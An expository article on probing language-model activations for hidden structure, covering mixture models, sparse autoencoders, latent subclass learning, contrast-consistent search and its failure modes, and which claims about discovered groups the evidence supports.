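# Hidden Structure Found by Probes: How to Tell Whether It Belongs to the Network

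## Probes that look for hidden groups, and what their findings are taken to show

Probing is a way to study what a neural network computes internally. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the numbers that appear at some intermediate stage, and fits a small second model, the probe, to those numbers while the network stays fixed. Usually the researcher has labels, such as whether each sentence is in the past tense, and tests whether the probe can predict them. Some probes get no labels, or only coarse ones, and sort the recorded numbers into groups that nobody defined beforehand. Researchers then look through the groups, name them, and often report them as something the network has learned. That last step can go wrong, partly because a sentence like "the network distinguishes four kinds of request" can mean quite different things, and partly because the groups could have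 come from something other than the network's learning.

### Activations and labelled probes

Most current language models are transformers: they split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At every layer the network holds one vector of numbers per token, and that vector is the token's activation. The three open models that Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examine all use vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer changes the vector by adding to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with some detail left out,

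$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens; $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ transforms each token's vector separately; and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention output is added. So the activation at layer 12 is the token's input vector plus whatever the twelve layers have added. Much of what a probe finds there may just be information carried over from the input text.

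The simplest probe is linear. For a yes-or-no property, it scores an activation $h$ by taking a weighted sum of its entries and adding an offset, $w^\top h + b$. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that best predict the labels on a set of examples. Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" for such linear classifiers, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

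Suppose a chat model declines some requests, and a researcher suspects that the refusal is already visible at layer 12, before the reply begins. She records the activation at the last token of each request, labels the request by whether the model went on to refuse, fits a probe on half the requests and tests it on the rest. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three refused requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three answered ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the refused request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Plain accuracy is less informative when one outcome is rare.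 If the model refuses 5% of requests, a probe that always predicts "no refusal" is right 95% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5.

A high AUROC on new requests shows that information about refusal can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activations. That is enough for some purposes. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detects inputs that trigger a backdoor in a language model. Its AUROC was above 0.99, which is nearly all an alarm needs. But a high AUROC does not show that the network uses the information, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers this the method's main limitation. Belinkov adds that a probing score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as the network.

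Low scores are also hard to interpret. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a toy case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* in which one number stores two features that are rarely active. The best linear read-out recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a read-out with one simple nonlinearity recovers nearly all of it.

### When the probe supplies the categories

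A labelled probe's failure can be detected by testing it on new inputs. If the activations carry no trace of refusal, for example, its predictions on new requests will be no better than chance. A latent-variable probe assigns inputs to groups or values for which it had no labels, so there are no correct answers to compare its output with. Some probes are partly labelled. In the latent subclass learning of *Asking without Telling* (2020), the researcher supplies a yes-or-no label and the probe divides the classes further.

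The standard unlabelled case is the Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as draws from several bell-shaped distributions, the components. Its density is

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of components, $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that comes from component $k$ (the shares add up to 1), $\mu_k$ is the component's centre and $\Sigma_k$ its spread and orientation. The model amounts to a story about how each point arose: pick a component at random according to the shares, then draw a point from it. Nobody observes which component produced which point. Bayes' rule turns the story around and gives the posterior probability that a point $x$ came from component $k$:

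$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}.$$

A one-dimensional example has two components, both with standard deviation 1. Component A is centred at 0 and has a share of 0.7, and component B is centred at 3 and has a share of 0.3. At $x = 2$, A's bell curve has height 0.054 and B's has height 0.242. Multiplying by the shares gives 0.038 for A and 0.073 for B, so the posterior probability of B is 0.073 / (0.038 + 0.073), or about 0.66. At $x = 1.5$, halfway between the centres, the curves are equally high, so the posterior probabilities equal the shares, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

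At $x = 10$, the posterior probability of B is 1 to ten decimal places, even though the point lies seven standard deviations from B's centre and B would almost never produce it. The posterior only compares the components with one another, so it can be high even when none of them fits the point. A probe that sorts nearly every activation with 99% confidence therefore has not shown that the groups exist.

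To fit the mixture, one looks for the shares, centres and spreads that make the observed data most probable. There is no direct formula for the answer, because the unknown memberships put a sum inside a logarithm. The usual way round this is expectation-maximization, which alternates two steps, as in the account given in *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025):

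1. Hold the components fixed and compute every point's posterior probabilities.
2. Hold those probabilities fixed and re-estimate each component from all the points, weighting each point by its probability of belonging there. The new centre, for instance, is a weighted average.

Each round never lowers the probability of the data under the model, and the procedure stops when the improvement becomes negligible. The final fit can depend on the starting values. The procedure also returns $K$ components for whatever $K$ the researcher chooses.

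Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures with up to 32,000 components to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In 4,096 dimensions, an unrestricted covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ has about 8.4 million free parameters per component, so they let each component vary along ten directions of its own and added a noise term that all components share. This simplification is sensible, but it is also the researchers' assumption about what a group looks like.

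A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, rather than assigning it to one group. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by its dictionary direction and sums the results to give a reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most coefficients to zero by penalising large ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of coefficients and zero the rest. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mostly used dictionaries with 64 times as many directions as the activation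 has entries, and kept 32 coefficients per token. Researchers then read the texts on which a direction is active and describe what they have in common, much as they would with the members of a mixture component.

### Four places a structure can come from

Suppose a mixture fitted to the layer-12 activations of refused requests returns four tidy components. Training may have led the network to treat four types of request differently. The components may also come from the input data. If the requests cover four topics with four vocabularies, almost any function of the text will separate them, even one unrelated to refusal. The architecture can contribute too, since each layer adds to the vector it receives and traces of the input token persist. Requests that end in a question mark may sit apart from those that end in a full stop for that reason alone. Finally, the components may reflect the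 probe's own assumptions, because the researcher specified in advance that there would be four and that each would be bell-shaped.

Heap and colleagues run the same analysis on networks with random weights to distinguish learned features from artefacts of the data or the architecture. The probe's own effect on the results is easier to overlook. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that common SAE designs differ in what they can find. Two of the three designs they analyse suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. The third suits concepts that differ by angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. Changing the design can reveal or hide a concept even when the network stays the same.

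In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) fitted a probe with eight available symbols to V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video and kept frozen during the probing. The probe replaces each activation with the nearest of eight learned reference vectors. Liu argues that, because the video model never changes, any structure in the symbols is "attributable entirely" to that model's representations. Freezing prevents the video model from adapting to the probe, but it doesn't show that all the structure comes from the model. A nearest-reference rule divides any set of points into cells, whether or not the points form distinct groups, and the videos differed from one another before any network processed them. Liu acknowledges that the method has a "cluster-forcing geometry" and reports that the action categories differed by degrees, without sharp boundaries. The study does support the narrower result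 that symbol frequencies differ between kinds of action.

### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose an auditor records layer-12 activations for 5,000 requests that a chat model refused and fits a four-component mixture to them. The auditor reads thirty requests from each component and names the components "violence", "illegality", "self-harm" and "beyond the model's abilities". The auditor then writes that "the layer-12 activations contain four kinds of refusal", which could mean any of five claims.

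The weakest claim, the summary claim, is that the four groups are a convenient description of the activations. Four clothing sizes can usefully describe human bodies in the same way, without implying that bodies come in four types. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) calls this a constructive aim of clustering, where the researcher splits the data for practical reasons whether or not the groups are essentially different. If four groups help the auditor choose which refusals to read, the summary claim is fine, even if the activations vary continuously, without separate groups.

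The distribution claim is that the activations really fall into these four groups, so other adequate methods would find them too. This is close to what Hennig calls a realist aim. The claim can fail even when the mixture fits perfectly, because two models can imply the same distribution of activations and still assign them to different concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows this with a small example. The claim can also fail when the categories are real in some other sense. Hennig's example is that men and women are real categories, yet their answers to an attitude survey may not form two clusters. Similarly, the chat model's developer may have a policy document with four headings, yet the activations in layer 12 may not cluster by those headings.

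The training claim is that the groups exist because of what the network learned, and not only because of its inputs or architecture. Violence and self-harm requests use different words, so even an untrained network would probably separate them to some extent. An untrained network doesn't refuse anything in a meaningful way, so a fair comparison has to give it the same 5,000 requests and look for the same four groups.

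The use claim is that the network's later computation depends on the groups. Testing it takes an intervention, which means changing an activation and observing the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. Activations that predict refusal are evidence that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful intervention supports a claim about the conditions tested, but does not identify a unique mechanism of refusal. With four kinds of refusal, pushing an ordinary request's activation towards the "illegality" centre might produce a refusal merely because all four centres lie in a general refusal direction. To support the claim that the network uses the separate kinds, moving an already refused request's activation from one group to another should change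 how the model refuses, but the model should still refuse.

The last claim is the naming claim, that each group corresponds to the concept in its name. The auditor's "self-harm" component might instead collect short first-person requests, many of which happen to concern self-harm. People tend to find a theme when they look for one, so a plausible label is weak evidence. Shafran and colleagues had a language model and graduate students label samples from their mixture components. Both could answer "no pattern" but rarely did. That may be because nearly all the components had a pattern, but it would also happen if readers could find a pattern in almost any pile of similar texts.

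These distinctions matter in practice, at least for labelled concepts. Kumar and colleagues tested four comparable claims about arithmetic in language models: that one can decode a concept such as a carry digit, that its activations form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to that concept and not to a related one, and that the output depends on the shape. Before any preprocessing, 89% of their 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept passed the decoding test. Across all preprocessing settings, 1,330 combinations reached a verdict on which concept the shape belonged to, and only 46 of those passed all four tests. They regard that count as conservative, since each test has its own threshold. Intervening on a shape changed the output about equally often whether the shape belonged to the probed concept or was inherited from a related one. Evidence that the output depends on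 a shape may therefore be of little help in determining which concept the shape belongs to.

The main checks on a finding like the auditor's bear on different claims, and each could turn up a different kind of bad news.

| Check | Claim it bears on | A result that would count against the finding |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe's training objective determines | Distribution, naming | Very different four-way groupings score equally well |
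| Whether the data can determine the mixture components | Distribution | Another set of components implies the same distribution of activations |
| The number of components | Summary, distribution | Three groups, or nine, describe new requests just as well |
| Spurious components | Distribution | Two components split one group that isn't bell-shaped |
| Random networks, labels and probes | Training | An untrained network yields the same four groups |
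| New seeds, new data and other kinds of probe | Distribution | A second fit moves a third of the requests to other groups |
| Intervention | Use | Moving activations between groups leaves the replies unchanged |
| Comparison with correlated attributes, such as length or topic | Naming | The "self-harm" group takes in any short first-person request |

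## Check what the probe's training objective leaves undecided

Fitting a probe minimizes its loss, but with a flexible probe, very different groupings of the same activations can reach the same loss. Something other than the loss must then determine which grouping the probe returns. This could be an extra penalty, the probe's limited form, the random starting values, or whichever pattern varies most in the activations. A researcher can learn a good deal about this before fitting anything by writing down the loss and checking whether an obviously wrong grouping would also make it small.

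### Classes hidden inside a yes-or-no label

Latent subclass learning is an early method of this kind, and its loss is simple enough to analyse completely. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney used it to test whether language models sort phrases into the kinds that linguists use. One of their tasks was about named entities, such as people, companies and dates. They trained the probe only on the labels "entity" and "not an entity", but its design makes it assign every phrase it labels "entity" to one of $N$ unlabelled classes.

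The probe computes a score $\ell_i(x) = W_i x$ for each class, where $x$ holds features of the phrase and $W_i$ holds learned weights. It then combines the scores:

$$P(\text{entity} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\ell_i(x)}\Big) = \frac{\sum_i e^{\ell_i(x)}}{1 + \sum_i e^{\ell_i(x)}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The log of the summed exponentials is close to the largest score, so one high score is enough for a "yes". Given a "yes", class $i$ has probability $e^{\ell_i(x)} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j(x)}$, and the probe assigns the phrase to the class with the highest score.

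The yes-or-no loss gives no reward for using more than one class, so the researchers added two penalties. Both rely on entropy, written $H$, which is 0 when a distribution sits entirely on one class and $\log N$ when it spreads evenly over all of them. With $C(x)$ for the class probabilities of input $x$, the penalties are

$$L_{\text{batch}} = \log N - H\big(\mathbb{E}_x\, C(x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{instance}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(C(x)\big).$$

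The batch penalty is small when the classes have equal shares of the data, and the instance penalty is small when each input belongs clearly to one class. The main experiments used 32 classes and a weight of 1.5 for each penalty. For each result, the researchers trained five probes and kept the one whose classes agreed best, on average, with those of the other four.

The table gives their named-entity results for BERT-large, a 24-layer transformer, from the preliminary runs they used to choose these settings. The effective number of classes is the exponential of the entropy of the class shares, so seven equally large classes count as 7. "Classes per input" is a similar measure of how many classes the probe spreads its probability over for a single phrase. Agreement is an F1 score against human labels. For each phrase, precision is the share of phrases in its class that have the same human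 label, and recall is the share of phrases with its human label that are in the same class. F1 combines the averages of the two.

| Loss | Effective number of classes | Classes per input | Agreement with gold labels | Accuracy on entity or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no loss only | 2.85 | 1.45 | .41 | .96 |
| With batch penalty | 4.78 | 31.23 | .27 | .96 |
| With instance penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | .23 | .93 |
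| With both penalties | 7.00 | 1.10 | .48 | .88 |

The gold labels have an effective number of 9.71. With the batch penalty alone, the probe used all 32 classes equally, but only by giving nearly every phrase almost the same probability of belonging to each. With the instance penalty alone, it put everything in one class. Only the two penalties together produced several distinct classes, and they tripled the error rate on the original task, from 4% to 12%.

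In the main experiments, the most striking classes matched familiar categories. Agreement for the gold label PERSON was .81 on ELMo, an older recurrent language model, and .48 on BERT-large. For DATE, agreement was higher on BERT-large (.70) than on ELMo (.38). Agreement over all the entity labels was .50 for both networks. A lexical baseline, which saw only BERT's fixed embeddings for pieces of words, reached .26, and putting every phrase in a single class scores .23. So word identity doesn't seem to account for most of the agreement.

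### Any partition will do, if the probe is flexible enough

Let $f(x)$ be the log-odds of "entity" that a fitted probe assigns to $x$. Now choose any other assignment of inputs to classes, with probabilities $s_i(x)$ that are positive and add up to 1 for each input. It could depend on the first letter of the phrase, or on a coin toss. Define new scores

$$\ell_i(x) = f(x) + \log s_i(x).$$

Then

$$\log \sum_i e^{\ell_i(x)} = \log\Big(e^{f(x)} \sum_i s_i(x)\Big) = f(x),$$

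so every yes-or-no prediction stays exactly the same, while the class probabilities are now $s_i(x)$. For example, take a phrase with $f(x) = 2$ and two classes. Scores of 1.89 and −0.30 put it in the first class with probability 0.9, and swapping the scores puts it in the second class with probability 0.9. Both versions give a probability of 0.88 that the phrase is an entity. The yes-or-no label determines $f$ and has no bearing on $s$.

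The penalties do depend on $s$, but only on how confidently and evenly it assigns inputs to classes. When their weights are equal, as here, their sum is a multiple of $\log N$ minus the mutual information between the input and its class, which is how much seeing the input tells you about the class. Any division of the data into 32 equal groups, with each input assigned confidently to one group, brings both penalties to zero or as close as one likes, regardless of what the inputs in each group have in common. There are about 69 billion ways to split even forty phrases into two equal groups. If a probe can compute any function of its input, this loss therefore doesn't determine which confident, even partition it returns.

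The actual probe was less free, because its class scores are linear in $x$. Suppose it splits entities into two classes along some direction $v$, with scores $c \cdot x + a\,(v \cdot x)$ and $c \cdot x - a\,(v \cdot x)$. A larger $a$ makes the split sharper. The log-odds of "entity" become

$$c \cdot x + \log\big(e^{a\, v \cdot x} + e^{-a\, v \cdot x}\big).$$

The second term is V-shaped with a rounded bottom at $v \cdot x = 0$, so no choice of the linear term $c \cdot x$ can cancel it. With $a = 1$, an input at $v \cdot x = 3$ has ten times the odds of being an entity as one at $v \cdot x = 0$ with the same $c \cdot x$. The split doesn't hurt accuracy if the non-entities stay near zero along $v$. But if they spread out as widely as the entities do, the probe will either mistake many of them for entities or have to weaken the split. We would expect accuracy to drop, as it did from .96 to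 .88, if the penalties forced splits along directions where the non-entities spread out this widely, but we can't tell from the table whether this was the cause.

A linear probe favours directions along which entities differ from one another and non-entities don't. This pattern is present in the activations, but it also depends on the non-entities, which the researchers drew at random from other noun phrases. Different non-entities would make different classes easier to learn. How easily the probe learns a split depends on geometry rather than meaning, so a split by capitalisation or phrase length may be easier to learn than one by type of entity. The activations also passed through a trained hidden layer to produce the features $x$. This loosens the geometric constraint, though Michael, Botha and Tenney limited the effect by using the smallest layer that kept 97% of the best yes-or-no performance.

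This suggests a test for the auditor with four kinds of refusal, if she uses a latent subclass probe on refused and answered requests. She can fit the probe once with free classes and once with the classes forced to be, say, four ranges of request length, then compare the loss on new requests. If the loss is about as low with the length classes, she can't use the training objective to justify reporting "violence" and "self-harm" instead.

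### Agreement with categories that people already use

*Asking without Telling* answers this ambiguity by arguing that, because a category "must be essentially *invented* without direct supervision", its agreement with a known category is strong evidence that the category is salient in the network's representations. The derivation above helps this argument, because if the loss allows an enormous number of partitions, the probe is very unlikely to find PERSON by luck.

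We can use the published figures to check how remarkable the agreement between classes and labels is. With all phrases in one class, precision for each label equals that label's share of the data, and the average precision of .13 is the sum of the squared shares. No label can then cover more than about 37% of the phrases, so agreement for any single label can't exceed about .54 in the one-class case. A partition that ignores the labels would typically do worse, since it loses recall and gains no precision. ELMo's .81 for PERSON and BERT's .70 for DATE are well above .54, but BERT's .48 for PERSON is below it and is therefore weak evidence.

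The probe never trained on gold labels, but the researchers used them to choose the penalty weights for the main experiments. They chose the weights for each row of the table by agreement with the labels, using BERT-large on named entities and on one syntactic task. This probably matters less than it sounds for PERSON, because two penalty weights can't encode which phrases are people, and the settings came from a different network than ELMo. It matters more for claims about the number of classes, because the weights directly affect that number and the researchers tuned them towards a human scheme.

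Their coreference task, in which the probe predicts whether two phrases refer to the same thing, also shows how unreliable the number of classes is. The gold scheme has a single positive class, but the probe on BERT-large returned an effective 15.57. Michael, Botha and Tenney take this as a sign that the method can find fine structure even when the labels are binary. The penalties could equally have produced the extra classes. Neither explanation fits all the results, since the lexical baseline returned only 1.60 classes on the same task, and BERT-large returned 3.87 on a relation task where the gold scheme has an effective 24.78. The penalties encourage splitting, and the features determine how much splitting raises the rest of the loss.

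The more serious limitation is that the argument only covers rediscoveries of known categories. The probes also separated small numbers from large ones, with the boundary at roughly seven, and divided the main semantic roles (who did what to whom) more finely than the gold scheme does. No independent labels existed for these classes, so a surprising match with a known category can't be evidence for them. An auditor who wants to discover unknown kinds of refusal will usually lack such labels too.

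### Truth as a rule that a probe must obey

Instead of rewarding tidy classes, a training objective can build in a rule that the wanted concept obeys and, with luck, few others do. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did this for truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches the activations without labels for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They hoped it could reveal knowledge stored in a model even when the model's output is false.

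CCS starts from yes-or-no questions. It turns each one into a contrast pair, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and records the network's activation for each. The activations of all the "yes" versions share whatever the word "yes" contributes, so the method subtracts their average, and does the same for the "no" versions. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability $p$ of being true. The loss for one question is

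$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term, confidence, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The loss treats "true" and "false" as opposites but doesn't determine which is which, so the researchers chose whichever direction gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation.

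Burns and colleagues tried this on ten datasets, training ten probes each time and keeping the one with the lowest loss. Accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (after an adjustment to balance their answers) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also tried a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions. For UnifiedQA, this lowered direct-answer accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. That is decent evidence that the probe found something other than what the model was about to output.

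*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss doesn't pick out truth. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether the question contains the letter "k", coded as 1 or 0. Set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is $\min\{h, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$, because one of the two numbers is always zero. Every yes-or-no property of the questions therefore achieves a perfect loss.

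Their second theorem covers probes with less than perfect scores. It uses a corrected confidence term, $\min\{p(x^+), p(x^-), 1 - p(x^+), 1 - p(x^-)\}^2$, which treats confident "true" and confident "false" alike. If a probe gives $p(x^+) = 0.9$ and $p(x^-) = 0.2$, its loss on that question is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. Replacing each probability with one minus itself flips the answer but leaves the loss at 0.02. Because one can do this for any subset of the questions, the original probe can be turned into one that gives any set of answers at the same loss. Latent subclass learning has the same kind of freedom, since one could replace $s$ without changing $f$.

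Farquhar and colleagues say that such probes exist in principle, but that a linear probe may be unable to express them. How much this limit helps depends on the amount of training data. When there are fewer training activations than entries in each activation, a linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling of its training pairs, and the limit shows only on new questions.

Their experiments show that the problem arises in practice. In one, they used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. They appended the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, then fitted CCS from 50 random starting points to activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead predicted the appended word with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods with no consistency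 rule, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance), also detected the word. Sentiment was still visible in the activations as a weaker grouping. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, was less affected, though some CCS probes still learned the word.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests why the word can matter even though it is the same in both halves of each pair. Networks seem to represent some combinations of features as features in their own right, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" depends slightly on whether "Banana" or "Shed" follows. Subtracting one average over all the prompts leaves a remainder that has opposite signs for the two words. A probe can use this remainder to give consistent and confident answers, which is all the loss requires.

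### Repairs to contrast-consistent search

To fix this, Laurito and colleagues take the midpoint of each pair, cluster the midpoints, and normalise the activations separately in each cluster. One half of each pair is true and the other false, so truth should roughly cancel in the midpoint, while the distracting word remains. On Mistral-7B with random appended words, this raised the accuracy of CCS from .53 to .77 and of the PCA method from .51 to .81, compared with .94 for a probe trained with labels.

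The repair made almost no difference to how much the accuracy of CCS depended on the prompt. Accuracy was .65 with the default prompt, .74 with instructions to take each claim literally and avoid common myths, and .76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. The probe may be detecting what a simulated speaker would believe, and clustering can't remove that. However, Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had, and on three models they failed to reproduce an experiment in which CCS picked up a fictional character's unstated opinion. These results don't affect the proof, but they show that how often the probe finds the wrong feature depends on the model and the prompt.

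Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested each half of the loss separately by fitting probes to the language model Llama-2-7b on five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency term, which supposedly captures the logic of truth. Preventing the trivial all-0.5 solution by other means didn't help the consistency-only probes. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions of high variance, and in these datasets the contrast between true and false happens to be one. That fits the banana experiment well, because the confidence term would pull the probe towards the appended word if the word produced more variance than sentiment did.

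Schouten and Bloem's replacement for CCS looks for directions where the two halves of each pair nearly cancel relative to how much the activations vary there. This is an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation with a direct solution, so random starting values no longer affect the result. It also returns a number for each candidate direction, which helps to show whether a dataset isolates one contrast or several. These numbers matter because the method gives the same answer every time, even if the objective favours the wrong contrast, whereas disagreement between runs of ordinary CCS could at least warn of a problem. On one dataset of sentence pairs, CCS accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, and Schouten and Bloem trace such instability to data that fail to isolate a single contrast.

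In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied a version of CCS to matched harmful and safe statements in 16 language models, and measured whether the results stayed consistent when a statement's polarity changed. As a control, they replaced the negation word with a meaningless marker. Scores fell for the models whose representations they consider aligned, which suggests that negation itself mattered in those models, not just the presence of an extra word. The control doesn't establish that the remaining contrast is about harm, because the harmful and safe statements could still differ in tone or topic.

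A later method drops the probe and searches for labels directly. It looks for a logically consistent set of answers that the language model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test designed to defeat it: the "better" of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing. No method could identify this preference without labels, but the test shows that an unsupervised search depends on which concepts are already salient to the model. The concept it returns may not be the one the researcher wants.

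Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one of their datasets, each statement has two unrelated labels, factual correctness and political leaning, and the prompt specifies which one to judge. Most methods found political leaning whichever label the prompt specified, so they did well on political leaning and badly on correctness. Combining several unsupervised predictors helped in some cases, as did mixing unsupervised training with labels from an easier task, but neither was reliable.

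### Reasoning strategies and the variable that does nothing

Most of the structure that researchers hope to discover has no rule like negation. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, consider a model that can solve the same problem in several ways, and try to recover those ways as a hidden variable $z$. They decompose the model's outputs instead of its activations, but the same question arises about what the training objective leaves undecided.

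Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to problem $x$. The decomposition has a router $r(z \mid x)$, which picks a strategy, and a generator $g(y \mid x, z)$, which writes a response using it. Together they should reproduce the original model:

$$\int r(z \mid x)\, g(y \mid x, z)\, dz \approx p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

During training, a third component $q(z \mid x, y)$ guesses the strategy from the finished response. The standard loss for such models is

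$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[-\log g(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,r(z \mid x)\big).$$

The first term measures how badly the generator predicts the response. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the router's distribution and is zero when the two are the same.

If the generator ignores $z$ and copies the original model, and $q$ equals $r$, the second term vanishes and the first becomes $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. No model can do better on average, because the training responses come from $p_\theta$. So a decomposition in which $z$ does nothing is already optimal. Training also starts near this solution, because the generator begins as a copy of the original model.

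A useful $z$ does not lower this loss. Suppose a problem has three equally likely strategies, and the strategy fully determines the response. Without $z$, the generator's term is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ because the strategy is uncertain, and the second term is 0. With a $z$ that reveals the strategy, the generator's term falls to 0 but the second term rises to 1.10, so the total is the same. The penalties in latent subclass learning forced some partition on the data, whereas this loss is the same with or without one.

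Altabaa and Lafferty change the first term in two ways. They divide it by the original model's average loss, so that it measures the fraction of that loss left over once $z$ is known. They also give more weight to tokens that the original model finds surprising. The surprisal of token $t$ is $b_t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, and the new term is

$$R = \frac{1}{c_\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q} \sum_t a_t \big[-\log g(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big], \qquad a_t = \frac{\alpha}{T} + (1 - \alpha)\, w_t.$$

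$c_\theta$ is the average loss, $T$ is the length of the response, $w_t$ grows with $b_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the mix of even weighting and surprisal weighting. The full objective is $R$ plus $\beta$ times the divergence.

The idea is that strategies are visible at branch points. To add 3, 7, 2 and 8, one can write "3+7=10" and then either "10+2=12" or "2+8=10". The token after the first step is hard to predict, and much of what follows is routine. In a ten-token response where the branch token has a surprisal of 1.10 and the other nine have 0.01 each, even weighting gives the branch token 10% of the weight, while weighting in proportion to surprisal gives it 92%.

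To test this, they built a benchmark of six kinds of task, including sorting, base conversion and linear equations, with three strategies for each. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on worked solutions that used the strategies equally often. A linear probe trained on strategy labels could read the strategy from the models' activations. They then trained the decomposition without strategy labels and tested whether $z$ transfers. They reused a $z$ drawn for one problem on another of the same kind and checked whether both responses used the same strategy. If $z$ had no effect, the strategies would match about one time in three.

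The solutions remained valid under both losses, but $z$ lined up with the strategies only under the new objective. Reversing the weights to favour unsurprising tokens made the alignment worse, which supports the branch-point explanation. For each version of the loss, the researchers report the best run over several values of $\beta$, so the reference strategies may have influenced which settings readers see, much as the gold labels did in latent subclass learning.

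The strategy that a region of the recovered variable $z$ represents can also depend on the task. In models trained on all six tasks, the same region can stand for one strategy in sorting and an unrelated one in addition, so an auditor who saw only the regions could easily give unrelated strategies the same name. The experiment planted three distinct procedures per task, so it shows that the method can find strategies when they exist and dominate the variation, but open-ended reasoning may not divide into such distinct strategies.

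The theory in the paper says something about when the right variable should win, although it leaves out the surprisal weights. Altabaa and Lafferty show that, for $\beta < 1$, minimising the loss amounts to choosing the assignment $q$ with the highest score

$$J(q) = I(Y; Z \mid X) - \frac{A(q)}{1 - \beta}.$$

The first term is the information that $z$ adds about the response once the problem is known. $A(q)$ is a penalty that is high when no simple router and generator can reproduce the assignment. If the true strategy scores higher than every assignment more than some distance $\delta$ away from it, the highest-scoring assignment lies within $\delta$ of the true strategy.

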